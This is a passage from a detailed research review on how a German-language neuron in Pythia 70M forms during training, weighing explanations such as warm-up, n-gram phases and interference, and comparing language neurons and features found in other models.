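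The measurements are consistent with both descriptions. Neuron 669 went from no detection to an F1 of 0.9 within 3,000 steps, then took another 17,000 to reach 0.97. Its effect on the loss grew for much longer. The neuron's formation was mostly quick if "the contextual neuron itself" refers to how well the neuron separates the languages, and slow if it refers to how much the model uses the neuron. The full paper is clearer because it treats the two separately. The workshop abstract also states that both parts "form independently early in training", so it is self-consistent only if gradual formation refers to something other than the neuron's first appearance.

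The phrase "second-order circuit" also implies that the early n-gram circuits are the same ones the neuron later controlled, which the checkpoints do not fully support. The evidence for this continuity is that the trigram loss stayed flat. But the loss would also stay flat if the model gradually replaced its early, ungated detectors with new ones that needed the German signal. In both cases, ablating the neuron would do more damage as training went on.

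Work on a larger Pythia model shows that such hidden change is possible. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) compared the internal features of Pythia 1B after about 1 billion tokens (roughly step 512, the checkpoint of the German improvement), 4 billion tokens and 286 billion tokens. They trained a single dictionary of features on activations from several checkpoints so that they could track each feature across them. The features changed from detecting particular tokens to detecting more abstract categories, such as nouns formed from verbs, and they kept changing after the model's accuracy had stopped improving.

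To tell whether training connected neuron 669 to an existing trigram circuit in Pythia 70M or replaced that circuit, a researcher would need to identify the late neurons that complete a trigram at step 10,000, when ablating neuron 669 has almost no effect, and again at step 143,000. If the same neurons completed the trigram at both steps and had only gained stronger input from neuron 669, the term "second-order circuit" would fit exactly. If the two sets barely overlapped, the model would have built a new circuit, with neuron 669 the only original part remaining.

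## Explanations: why the parts appear together and why the gate follows

Two changes seen in the training checkpoints need explaining. At about step 512, the model improved at English, German and the 189 trigrams at the same time, and many neurons began to distinguish the two languages. Later, the model came to depend on neuron 669 for the trigrams, although this hardly improved its predictions of them.

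### Learning-rate warm-up

Quirke and colleagues suggest that the learning-rate warm-up might partly explain the early jump. At the start of training the weights are random and the gradients unreliable, so large updates can do lasting damage. Developers therefore raise the learning rate gradually, in Pythia over the first 1,430 steps, which are 1% of the run. The peak for the 70M model is 0.001, the highest in the suite according to Biderman and colleagues, and the rate then falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of the peak. During warm-up, the rate at step t is

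learning rate = 0.001 × t / 1,430

Biderman's team trained the models with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by its typical recent size, so the learning rate largely determines how far a weight moves in one step. The sum of the learning rates up to a given step is therefore a rough measure of how far training could have moved the weights by then. At step t, this sum equals about t² / 2,860 steps at the peak rate. It is 23 at step 256, 92 at step 512 and 350 at step 1,000, roughly quadrupling from each of these checkpoints to the next.

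All the weights share one learning rate, so if training started slowly and then accelerated, the model would learn every ability faster at once. If that caused the jump, the German neuron and the trigrams need not be related in any other way. Quirke's team therefore ask whether they saw "an idiosyncrasy of the optimizer or a natural phase transition".

### Stretching the warm-up tenfold

One way to find out is to change the warm-up and see whether the jump changes. Belrose and colleagues, whose team included Lucia Quirke, retrained Pythia 14M and 70M with a warm-up of 14,300 steps. In such a run the learning rate at step 512 is 3.6% of its peak instead of 36%. The date of the jump would then depend on its cause:

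| What sets the date of the jump | Normal warm-up | Tenfold warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| number of tokens seen | step 512 | step 512 |
| sum of the learning rates so far | step 512 | about step 1,600 |
| learning rate reaching 36% of its peak | step 512 | about step 5,100 |

The figure of 1,600 comes from solving t² / 28,600 = 92.

Belrose's team measured the effect on their artificial text, which matches the Pile only in the frequencies of single tokens or short sequences. In the standard Pythia runs, the loss on the two simplest kinds of text rises after its early low point until about step 1,000, then falls again. The rise is consistent with the model having begun to use longer patterns, which this text lacks. The team attributes the second fall to in-context learning, in which the model infers a passage's statistics from the passage's earlier tokens. Pythia 12B, for example, did this for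 text built from token pairs only after step 8,000.

They report that the longer warm-up "did not consistently affect" the overall shape of these curves, so the stages do not depend on a short warm-up. They also found a similar progression from simple to complex statistics in image classifiers, including one they trained without warm-up.

The result is weaker evidence about when the stages happened, because a curve can keep its shape and still shift to a later step. A shift from step 512 to step 1,600 is less than two doublings, so it would look small on a logarithmic axis. The experiment also used artificial text rather than German, and it did not measure the German neuron or the trigrams. The result makes it unlikely that warm-up created the stages of early learning, but warm-up may still have determined when they happened.

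Training with more seeds does not settle the question of dates either. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine training runs at each of five sizes from 14M to 410M parameters, with new starting weights and differently composed batches. At around step 1,000, the models began to give non-random answers to multiple-choice questions, and agreement between seeds on those answers peaked at about 0.7, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, before levelling off near 0.5. The paper cites earlier work that found several kinds of attention circuit forming in Pythia models between steps 1,000 and 5,000, whatever the model's size.

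A burst of early learning is thus typical of Pythia. But the runs that show it all used the same warm-up and the same number of tokens per step, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of the two.

### The order in which models learn n-grams

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) analysed 1,418 checkpoints from the Pythia models, replications of GPT-2, and 18 models trained for the study. Those 18 covered three architectures, with six seeds each: the Pythia transformer, Mamba (a state-space model) and RWKV (a modern recurrent network). All three architectures received the same text in the same order for 4,000 steps.

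The researchers tested the model on about 78,000 English words, each at the end of a sentence fragment. For each word, they recorded the log-probability the model gave it. They also estimated its probability by counting sequences of one to five words in the training corpus. With three-word sequences, the estimate for "security" after "the social" is the number of times "the social security" occurs divided by the number of times "the social" occurs.

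The models' predictions first correlated most strongly with single-word frequencies, then with two-word counts, and so on up to five-word counts. This order held in all three architectures and from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of the 18 new models correlated with one another at 0.93 or more, even across architectures.

A second analysis predicted the model's log-probabilities from three quantities: the word's frequency, its five-word estimate, and its similarity in meaning to the context. The weight on frequency rose from about zero to a peak, where the three quantities explained 86% to 98% of the variation, depending on the model. It then fell while the weight on the five-word estimate grew, and both later levelled off. The weight on frequency fell less in small models. A neuron that boosts common German words, as neuron 669 does, is therefore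 probably more useful to a 70M model than to a much larger one.

The timing of the phases in this study is relevant to the warm-up question. The models trained on OpenWebText, a corpus of web pages, processed about half a million tokens per step, compared with two million for Pythia. If the number of tokens processed determined when each phase began, these models should have needed about four times as many steps as Pythia to reach it. They generally needed fewer, which is evidence against the first row of the table above.

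The explanation in the second row also has a problem. Pythia 410M has a peak learning rate of 0.0003, so its summed rate doesn't reach the 70M model's step-512 level until about step 930. Yet Michaelov and colleagues found that larger Pythia models generally entered the phases earlier. A larger model may not need to move each weight as far, so the learning rate could still be a cause, but no single simple quantity seems to determine the timing.

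If German follows the same order, the model should learn which German words are common slightly before it learns German trigrams. The study used only English words, and the saved checkpoints near step 512 are too far apart to check this. Still, the study makes it less surprising that the parts appear together, since word frequencies and short completions are both learned early in training.

### Plateaus and jumps at a constant learning rate

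A theoretical result may explain why models pause between these stages. Varre, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers*, proved that, in a simplified transformer, solutions that use only short n-grams are nearly stationary points of the loss. At a stationary point the gradient is zero, so training stalls until noise or the curvature of the loss moves the weights away.

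An invented example shows why the gradient vanishes. Suppose tokens A and D are equally likely to come before token B, and the token after B is C 80% of the time when A came first and 20% of the time when D did. A model that uses only B does best by giving C a probability of 50%, which is 30 points too low when A came first and 30 points too high when D did. The gradient for a weight is the model's error times that weight's influence on the prediction, averaged over all contexts. At these solutions, every weight's influence depends only on the short context, so it is the same in both cases and the errors cancel. No small change to a single weight helps, although a model that used both tokens would do much better.

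Varre's team also trained a small model to observe this. Each 32-token training sequence followed its own random trigram rules over a vocabulary of five tokens, so the model had to infer the probabilities from the sequence. The model had two attention layers, with two heads in the first, and trained for 16,384 steps at a constant learning rate of 0.01. At first both heads attended evenly to all earlier tokens. Then both shifted to the previous token, and the loss plateaued near that of a model that predicts from token pairs alone. Later one head switched to the token before that, and the loss dropped to the next level.

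Such jumps therefore do not need a warm-up. The experiment also suggests why so many trigrams could improve together. When one head switched in Varre's model, every trigram became available at once, because they all depended on information from the same earlier position. Predicting trigrams in Pythia similarly requires an attention head to bring the previous token's identity forward. Such heads would help with both English and German sequences. Detecting German also requires attention to collect evidence from earlier tokens, though from many positions instead of one.

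The analogy is loose because Pythia stores its trigrams in its weights, whereas Varre and colleagues studied sequences that the model works out from each context. Their model also has no MLP layers, and their proof holds only in the limit of infinitely long sequences. Still, if the idea is right, a new run with closely spaced checkpoints should show heads that attend to the previous token forming just before the trigram loss falls, even with a different warm-up. The warm-up explanation does not predict this.

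This evidence most plausibly means that early learning passes through stages whatever the learning-rate schedule, and that the schedule helps determine when the stages occur and how close together they are. Retraining Pythia 70M so that its early stages are more spread out, then probing it for German neurons, would test this directly.

### Skills learned in discrete jumps

The second puzzle matters for a wider theory of how networks learn. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that what a network learns comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact or a small algorithm, and at any moment the network either has it or lacks it. Their hypothesis has three parts:

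- Performance depends only on which quanta the network has learned.
- Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful first.
- The frequencies with which text calls for the quanta follow a power law.

In symbols, the k-th quantum helps on a share of the data proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant. If each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount wherever it applies, a network that has learned the first n has an average loss of

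loss = minimum loss + constant × n^−α

This curve is smooth, although it is made up of separate jumps. Michaud's team also consider how long each quantum takes to learn. If the number of steps is inversely proportional to how often the quantum applies, then with α = 0.4 the tenth quantum takes about 25 times as many steps as the first, and the hundredth about 630 times as many.

An experiment on an artificial task with 500 subtasks demonstrated the idea. In each subtask, the network had to decide whether the sum of three particular bits in a 100-bit string was odd or even. Some subtasks came up far more often than others. The loss on each subtask stayed level and then dropped, but the drops came at different times, so the average loss fell smoothly.

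Results from real language models are less clear-cut. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens from the Pile. The loss fell abruptly at one model size on a few tokens, but it fell at several sizes on most. They interpret this second group as tokens that benefit from more than one quantum.

The slow growth in reliance on neuron 669 could fit this theory. Each of the 189 trigrams might have acquired its gate in a short jump. If those jumps were spread evenly between steps 20,000 and 90,000, average reliance would climb steadily even though no single trigram's did. Plotting each trigram's dependence at every checkpoint would show whether the changes were abrupt or gradual. Several gradual curves would still not refute the theory, since a trigram might depend on several late neurons that each connected at a different time.

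Quirke and colleagues raise two other observations that fit the theory less easily. The first is that German and English trigrams improved at about the same time, in a shared early jump. German is a tiny fraction of the Pile, so the theory predicts that the model would learn German trigrams well after equally predictable English ones. If warm-up bunched the jumps together, however, the timing reflects the optimiser and is little evidence about quanta. The second is that the gate formed without reducing the trigram loss. The theory orders skills by how much they reduce the loss, so a change that does not reduce it has no place in that order.

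Quirke's team say that this complicates the quantization model without falsifying it. They suggest that some circuits rearrange existing mechanisms and may form differently from those that directly improve predictions. The gate may also have reduced the loss on other text, since the theory concerns the loss on all the training text and the 189 trigrams are a tiny, carefully chosen part of it.

### Interference from English text

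Quirke's team favour the explanation that the gate reduces interference, though they present it as speculation. The late layers store many n-grams in shared neurons, so unrelated text can partly trigger a detector for a German sequence. If the detector works only in German text, those false activations disappear.

They make the argument in words, but the toy gate described earlier puts numbers on it. As before, m is the match with the start of a German trigram, which can now be partial, and g is the German signal. Compare a detector that ignores the language with one that uses it:

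ungated output = max(0, m − 0.5)

gated output = max(0, m + g − 1.5)

| Text | m | g | Ungated output | Gated output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, full match | 1.0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| German, partial match | 0.6 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| English, partial match | 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| English, full match | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

The two detectors behave identically on German text. The gate helps only in other languages, where the ungated detector outputs 0.1 on a partial match and the gated one outputs zero. Because the trigram test uses only German prompts, it could not have measured this benefit, so the interference account predicts a flat trigram loss.

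The leaks can raise the loss noticeably if there are enough of them. If, as before, an output of 0.5 adds 3 to the logit of the German completion, a leak of 0.1 adds 0.6. That would raise a completion with a probability of 1% to 1.8% and add about 0.008 nats to the loss on the correct English token. If 20 detectors leaked at once, each raising a different wrong token from 1% to 1.8%, the loss would rise by about 0.15 nats.

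Even a much smaller leak could matter to training because German is so rare in the data. By the earlier estimate, German parliamentary text makes up about one token in 2,500, so reducing the loss by 0.0001 nats on every other token would lower the total loss as much as reducing it by 0.25 nats on each of those German tokens. On an English loss of around 3 nats, the change would be too small to see in a plot. Ablating neuron 669 on English would not reveal it either, since the neuron is already off there.

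A good objection to this account comes mostly from Gurnee and colleagues. Interference does the most harm when features occur together. When only one is present, which they call alternating interference, a threshold is usually enough because that feature gives a much stronger signal than the absent one. They also argue that n-grams produce an unusually clear gap between true and partial matches. The false alarms in the table are alternating interference, so a higher threshold could remove them without a German neuron. For example, max(0, m − 0.7) gives zero for a partial match of 0.6.

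A higher threshold works only when genuine matches score clearly above near-misses. In a crowded layer, noise from other features could lower a genuine German match to 0.65 while an English near-miss reached 0.6. An ungated threshold of 0.6 would output zero for the English near-miss but only 0.05 for the German match. The gated detector would output 0.15 for the German match and zero for the English near-miss. No threshold can help when the same two tokens occur in both languages with different continuations, because m is 1 in both. Gating is most useful in these two situations, but nobody has counted how often they arise in Pythia 70M.

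Gurnee's team also describe a way for context to free up neurons. For example, 100 neurons could each respond to one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. Because the two contexts never occur together, later layers can use a context signal to tell which meaning applies. A late neuron in Pythia might similarly respond to both a German sequence and an English one, with neuron 669 distinguishing them. The gain would then come from whatever else the neuron could do. This may be close to what Quirke's team mean by "internal memory management", the other half of their guess.

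The interference account can also loosely explain the slow growth. If the connection reduces the loss per token only slightly, its gradient is small and it forms slowly. The model may also store more sequences as training continues, as the match with longer n-grams in Michaelov's study suggests. That would crowd the late layers further and make a gate more useful.

### Moving an existing function onto neuron 669

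The gate might also have formed before the late layers came to depend on neuron 669. Early in training the model had many German detectors, 229 of which scored well at some checkpoint. Together they could have supplied the German signal to the late layers from the beginning. As most of them changed function during training, neuron 669 would have become the main source of that signal. The late layers would then have grown more dependent on this one neuron while their dependence on German stayed the same.

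The toy gate shows how this could look. Suppose that at step 10,000 fifty neurons each contribute 0.02 to g, so that g is 1 in German. On a full match the output is 0.5, and ablating one neuron lowers it only to 0.48. Now suppose that by the end of training neuron 669 contributes 0.8 and the others 0.2 in total. The intact output is still 0.5, but ablating neuron 669 gives 1 + 0.2 − 1.5 = −0.3, so the unit shuts off. The intact loss would stay flat while the ablation loss climbed, as Quirke's team observed, even though the gate itself never changed.

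This account explains the flat trigram loss without assuming a hidden benefit on English text. It also explains why ablating the early detectors one at a time had so little effect, since any one of them would be redundant.

The main weakness of this explanation is timing. Most of the 229 detectors had stopped separating the languages by step 5,000. If neuron 669 had inherited their function then, the model should have relied on it heavily soon afterwards. But ablating it at step 10,000 raised the German loss by only 0.4%, and the reliance kept growing for tens of thousands of steps. For the explanation to hold, the signal would have to come from somewhere else, such as many weaker detectors that never reached the F1 of 0.85 that Quirke's team required. That is possible, because a neuron with a mediocre score still carries some information about the language, and a sum over hundreds of them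 could carry a lot.

The relocation account also doesn't explain why training would concentrate the signal. A plausible reason is that this frees the other neurons for different work, but nobody has measured that benefit either. So far, a newly formed gate explains the timing somewhat better, while relocation explains the flat loss with fewer assumptions.

### Experiments that would separate the accounts

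The two accounts imply different behavior at step 10,000. If the gate is new, the model at that step should complete German trigrams regardless of the surrounding language. If an older gate moved onto neuron 669, the model should already suppress these completions in English text.

Researchers could test this by running the English-prompt test proposed earlier, which puts the trigrams after common English tokens, at both step 10,000 and the end of training. They could also use German prompts at step 10,000 and ablate all the neurons that carry any information about the language together instead of one at a time.

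| Measurement | If the gate is new | If the gate moved |
|---|---|---|
| German completion after English words, step 10,000 | likely | unlikely |
| German completion after English words, step 143,000 | unlikely | unlikely |
| Damage from ablating all German detectors together, step 10,000 | small | large |

The first two rows have a flaw, because the model may also learn better English continuations for the same two tokens during training. That would lower the German completion's probability without any gate. Setting neuron 669 in the final model to its usual activation on German text would check for this, since only gated completions should become likely again.

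A result in favour of a new gate would still not show that its purpose is to reduce interference. To test that, researchers would have to measure the gate's value on non-German text. They could run the final model on English, code and other languages with neuron 669 set to its German level, passing the altered value only to layers 4 and 5 and leaving the neuron's direct contribution to the logits unchanged. In the toy model, this makes every gated detector ungated again, so the rise in loss estimates how much loss the closed gate prevents. It would be an upper estimate, because the change would also disrupt other computations that use the neuron. Even a rise of a few ten-thousandths of a nat per token would be enough to justify the gate, so the test would need many millions of tokens. If the loss did not rise at all, the interference explanation would lose its main support.

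## Evidence from other models: language neurons, language features and gating since 2023

The findings on neuron 669 come from one training run of one small model. In the trained model, a single unit detects German, removing it harms performance on German text, and later layers depend on it. Studies since 2023 have found the first two properties in many other models, though usually for groups of units. Evidence for the third is indirect, and there is almost no evidence on when such a dependence forms.

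### Units that detect a language

In *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons specific to English, German, French, Spanish, Chinese or Japanese in eight models with 560 million to 13 billion parameters. They averaged each neuron's activation over each of 3,000 texts, 500 per language. For German, they scored how well that average ranked the German texts above the rest, and they did the same for the other languages. They kept the 1,000 highest-scoring and 1,000 lowest-scoring neurons for each language. The lowest-scoring neurons for German also help identify it, because they are less active on German than on other languages.

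This search always returns 2,000 neurons, so it does not show how many good German detectors a model has. In XGLM 564M, a multilingual model, the German set shared between 34 and 74 neurons with each other language's set. Two random sets of that size would share only about 18, though the team calls the overlap slight.

Kojima's six languages also leave out Dutch and Swedish, which are hard for a detector to distinguish from German. *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models* (2025) covers 12 languages and reports, as Gurgurov and colleagues did, that related languages share more of their neurons than unrelated ones.

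Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, used a stricter measure. For each neuron they computed the share of tokens in each language on which its activation is above zero. They rescaled these shares to add up to 1 and took the entropy:

entropy = −Σ share · ln(share)

A neuron that is equally active in all seven languages has an entropy of ln 7, or 1.95. One that is active on 60% of French tokens and 5% of the tokens in each other language has an entropy of 1.23. The team kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. In Llama 2 70B they also required a neuron to be active on more than 51.5% of the tokens in at least one language, which rules out neurons that detect only a few common words.

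About 23,000 of the model's 2.29 million neurons passed. Each non-English language had roughly 5,000 to 6,200 of them, but English, which makes up about 90% of the training text, had only 836. Tang's team did not test German, but the imbalance fits Pythia 70M, where the known neuron is active on German, the rare language, and inactive on English, as if English were the default.

Neuron 669's location fits less well with the two teams' results, since both found language neurons mostly in the first and last few layers. In Llama 2 70B, the second layer has about 7,000, while layers 5 to 47 have about 100 each. Neuron 669 is in the fourth of six layers, although every layer of such a small model is close to the start or end. Language neurons also don't always cluster near the input. Tang's team counted almost none in the first nine of BLOOM 7B's 30 layers.

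Neurons are not the only units that researchers can test. The sparse autoencoders mentioned earlier compute their units, called features, from a layer's activations x:

features = ReLU(encoder weights · x + encoder bias)

reconstruction = decoder weights · features + decoder bias

One feature can combine many neurons, so the method can isolate a language signal that no single neuron carries.

In an informal early experiment, a researcher trained such an autoencoder, with about 2,000 features, on Pythia 70M's residual stream after layer 2. One feature was active mostly on tokens that were clearly parts of German words. Neuron 669 reads this stream, so part of its German signal may already come from earlier layers. But the label "German" is tentative because it came from looking at examples, not from a measurement. The feature may also respond to German-looking tokens without containing any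 information about the surrounding text.

In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) directly tested the role of the surrounding text in Gemma 2 2B and 9B and Llama-3.1-8B, though not for German. For each feature, they subtracted its mean activation on nine other languages from its mean activation on the target language. In most languages, this difference was far larger for one feature than for the rest.

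They then had GPT-4o write short sentences that ended in a noun, and replaced the noun with its equivalent in another language. In Gemma 2 2B, the Spanish feature was more active on a French or Korean noun at the end of a Spanish sentence than on the same noun alone, and even more active when the final noun was also Spanish. The French feature was less active on French nouns that followed Spanish text.

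This experiment is close to the test with "die" that would separate a context neuron from a detector of typical German words. The result supports the idea of a unit that tracks the language of a passage, although the current token still matters. The experiment used only five sentences per language.

### How context reaches a neuron in GPT-2 Small

Neither a probe nor an autoencoder shows how earlier words come to influence such a unit. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* works this out for the first layer of GPT-2 Small. An attention head gives each earlier token i a weight:

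weight(i) = position score(i) × content score(i) / sum of these products over all tokens

The position score depends on where the token is, and the content score on which token it is. The denominator is awkward because it depends on the whole text. For six of the heads, however, attention is spread widely and depends only weakly on content, so the denominator varies little between ordinary texts. The method measures it once, on a calibration text, and then treats it as a constant. The six heads' combined input to a neuron becomes a sum:

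input from context ≈ Σ position score(i) × contribution(token i)

Researchers can use the model's weights and the measured denominators to calculate how much each token in the vocabulary contributes to a neuron's activation. This lets them list the words that raise or lower the activation when they occur nearby, without running the model on a large corpus.

For neuron 704, which distinguishes Commonwealth from American English, the tokens with the largest positive contributions include "London", "BBC", "favour" and "organisation", and those with the most negative include "color", "center", "Texas" and "baseball". The neuron was not active on the calibration text, so the pattern cannot have come from that text.

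The study checked the approximation by always putting the word "the" at the position being tested, so that only the context varied. Across 1,000 web texts, the median correlation between the estimated and true inputs was 0.95, and 14% of the variance was unexplained. The estimate is worse for text with an unusual share of common function words, such as the Bible. DeepSeek R1, a language model, wrote the topic labels for the hundred or so neurons in the appendix, so the word lists are better evidence than the labels.

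A German neuron could work the same way, with "und" and "nicht" raising its input and "the" and "of" lowering it. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens, and each German word contributes 5. If half the tokens are German words, they would supply 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, while one German word in an English passage would supply 0.05. Such a neuron would barely respond to a stray "Kindergarten" and would be unreliable at the start of a text.

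The study doesn't show that neuron 669 works like this. Pythia encodes positions by rotating the vectors that attention compares, so according to the study, which of two tokens an attention head attends to more may depend on their positions. The neurons in Pythia's layer 0 also receive no context. Neuron 669 is in layer 3, so its input has passed through three layers, and a sum over individual words may no longer describe that input.

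### Switching language units off and on

Tang's team tested the second property by setting the neurons for one language to zero and having Llama 2 70B answer open-ended questions in several languages. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10.

| Neurons set to zero | Chinese answers | Japanese answers | French answers | Spanish answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4.30 | 2.86 | 4.19 | 3.51 |
| random set | 4.18 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.35 |
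| Chinese | 2.46 | 2.31 | 3.56 | 2.96 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 1.84 | 3.69 | 3.07 |
| French | 3.69 | 2.76 | 2.50 | 2.29 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 2.01 |

Each language's score fell most when its own neurons were zeroed, and zeroing random neurons did little damage. But zeroing the Spanish neurons lowered the French score by 1.62, almost as much as zeroing the French ones (1.69). The effect is much more selective between distant languages than between close ones. Testing neuron 669 on Dutch or Swedish might give a similar result.

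The number of neurons is the bigger difference. Tang's French set has 6,082 neurons, or 0.27% of the model. The same share of Pythia 70M would be about 33 neurons. The table supports the claim that a small set of units matters for a language, but doesn't show that any single unit does. It is also consistent with the smaller effect of a single context neuron in larger Pythia models.

Even a full set of language-specific neurons may not include everything a model uses for a language. According to *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025), a model processes a language with neurons specific to it and others shared with a few languages, and switching off both groups does more harm than switching off the first alone. Gurgurov and colleagues found that setting neurons to zero was not enough to make models fall back from one language to another, so they used −1 in Llama-3.1-8B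 and −2.5 in Mistral-Nemo. The activation function in Llama models never goes below about −0.28. If the team replaced that function's output, −1 is a value the neurons never take in normal use, and some of the effect may come from later layers receiving unusual input.

Sparse features give a similar picture with far fewer units. Deng's team removed a feature by subtracting its direction from the residual stream:

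x′ = x − (d · x) d

where d is the feature's direction, scaled to length 1. Removing a language's top two features raised the loss on that language much more than on others, by amounts that varied widely between layers. In several layers of Gemma 2 2B, however, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish.

Deng and colleagues call the two French features synergistic because, in some layers, removing both raised the French loss by more than the sum of the increases from removing each alone. Two features that never interact would show the same effect because loss is a nonlinear function of the logits, as in the worked example for neuron 669's two routes. The team saw no synergy on Spanish or Japanese text, where the effects were mostly smaller and the relationship between logits and loss is closer to linear.

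Researchers can also force language neurons on, but nobody has published this experiment for neuron 669. Kojima's team fixed the 2,000 German neurons at their median value on German text and had each model write 100 texts from an empty prompt. The table gives the share of those texts that were in German.

| Model | No intervention | Top 1,000 fixed | Bottom 1,000 fixed | Both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
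| XGLM 564M | 0% | 89% | 31% | 95% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 0% | 60% | 0% | 86% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 2% | 6% | 23% |

BLOOM is the surprising case because its official training mixture includes no German. Some German text must have been included anyway, as it was in Pythia's mostly English corpus.

Forcing on a model's German neurons does not always produce sensible German. When XGLM was asked to translate an English sentence into an unnamed target language with these neurons forced on, it tended to output the word "Deutsch". The same intervention worked much better in Llama 2 7B, where it raised the share of sentences translated into German from 0% to 66% and brought the translations closer to the reference. When the prompt named Japanese as the target, the explicit instruction outweighed the German neurons, and the model produced German only 2% of the time.

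These experiments show that a large set of neurons can be enough to produce German, but they don't show that the model needs those neurons, nor do they isolate any single one. In XGLM 564M, the share of Spanish text generally rose with the number of neurons fixed, up to somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000. Fixing more than that severely degraded the text.

### Whether later layers use the signal

Quirke and colleagues used patching to separate neuron 669's direct effect from its effect through later layers. Tang's, Kojima's and Deng's experiments did not separate the two.

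Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, come closer, and German is one of their five languages. They trained GPT-2-style models on mixtures in which English made up between 20% and 90% of the text, then trained a cross-layer transcoder for each model. A cross-layer transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each of its features reads the input of one MLP layer and helps to reproduce the outputs of that layer and all later ones. They used these features to build attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly each feature feeds into others on a given prompt.

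A few features in the last layers were active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in a single language. They were mostly inactive at the start of a text, where English, French and German are hard to tell apart. In the graphs, these features got their input from early-layer features and token embeddings. When the team zeroed the late features of one language and added those of another, taken from a translated prompt, the right word in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking, but making it the top prediction usually took further changes.

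This supports the general idea that later layers read a language signal from earlier ones, but it does not test the gate on German word sequences. Harrasse's late features promote the words of a language, which is more like neuron 669's direct boost to common German words than like a detector that completes a trigram only in German text. The graphs hold attention and the nonlinear functions fixed, so each connection counts as a separate addition. They can show that a late feature receives a language signal, but not that the feature would fail without it.

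The language signal may also play a different role in larger models. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) describes features for grammatical number, gender and tense in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B that work across many languages. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of its research on Claude, reports features shared by English, French and Chinese. If a model represents the meaning of a sentence in a form shared across languages, it needs the language signal mainly to choose the right words for its output.

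Harrasse's 12-layer models have this arrangement, with features shared across languages in the middle layers and language-specific features in the early and late layers, but the four-layer model does not. The four-layer model has 68.5 million parameters, about as many as Pythia 70M, so the German neuron may be in a model too shallow for a shared middle stage.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, part of the research behind Anthropic's summary, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a transcoder with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to a review of the paper, their multilingual experiments used prompts about words such as "small" and "hot". The team could separately swap the operation (synonym for antonym), the word it applied to, or the language, and the model's answer changed to match.

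To give the opposite of "small" in French, a model has to combine the idea of largeness with a signal for French. A unit for "grand" that needs both inputs would be the same kind of gate as the toy unit for German trigrams, but the results of the swaps can be explained without one. Suppose one signal added 3 to the logits of "large" and "grand", and another added 3 to the logits of every French word, including "grand". Only "grand" would get 6, which makes its odds about 20 times those of any word that got 3. Changing either signal alone would then change the answer as expected.

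Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their case studies come from these successes. The features belong to a replacement model that only approximates Claude, although the team tests its conclusions by intervening on Claude itself.

In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) avoid that approximation by patching the model's own residual stream. They chose sentences that Gemma 3 4B translates well in one language direction and badly in another. They copied the vector at the last prompt token from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time, and scored the output by its overlap with a reference translation.

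When the good run was a translation into English, patching at layer 15 of the model's 34 raised the score by 8.0 points over the unpatched output, and patching at layer 16 raised it by 28.5. The gain at layer 16 was the same when the vector came from an unrelated sentence, and slightly larger when it was the average over all the good runs. So the vector at that layer supplied an instruction to write in English but no information about the sentence. Between 68% and 94% of the outputs were in English. Information about the content began to transfer at layer 17, and the choice of a particular language other than English came only at layer 24.

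The order is different in Pythia 70M, where the German signal appears in layer 3 and the word completions come after it. The tasks also differ, because Gemma's prompt specifies the output language while Pythia has to infer it from the text.

Qian and Scherrer's results with sparse features more directly limit how far single units can explain language control. The switch to English behaved like one direction in the residual stream, but no set of sparse features reproduced it. The later distinction between related languages showed up clearly in sparse features, but changing the vector at the last prompt token did not alter the model's choice. The pattern held across Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. These results suggest that a unit can track a language without controlling it where researchers intervene, and that the controlling signal may not belong to any single unit. Neuron 669 both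 tracks and controls German, which may make it unusual.

### Language information across checkpoints

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the late-forming gate in another model or another training run of Pythia 70M. Part of the reason is that the test needs training checkpoints. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, describe BLOOM as the only recent multilingual model family with public checkpoints.

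They used those checkpoints to test which layers the language of a text can be read from. For each layer of BLOOM 560M, they trained a logistic-regression probe on the whole activation vector at one random token per sentence. At step 1,000, the probes identified the language well in every layer. By step 400,000, accuracy in the first layer had fallen to 57%. Across the layers after it, accuracy rose until layer 5, fell again until layer 14, and recovered in the last layers. Most of the decline came after step 100,000.

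The early success is consistent with Pythia 70M, where neuron 669 separated German from English well by step 3,000. The later decline somewhat resembles what happened to the many German neurons in Pythia that stopped detecting German. The comparison is loose, because a probe on a whole vector can combine weak evidence from hundreds of neurons, and the Pythia neurons faded by about step 5,000. Riemenschneider and Frank did not ablate the language signal at any checkpoint, so their results don't show whether later layers had come to depend on it.

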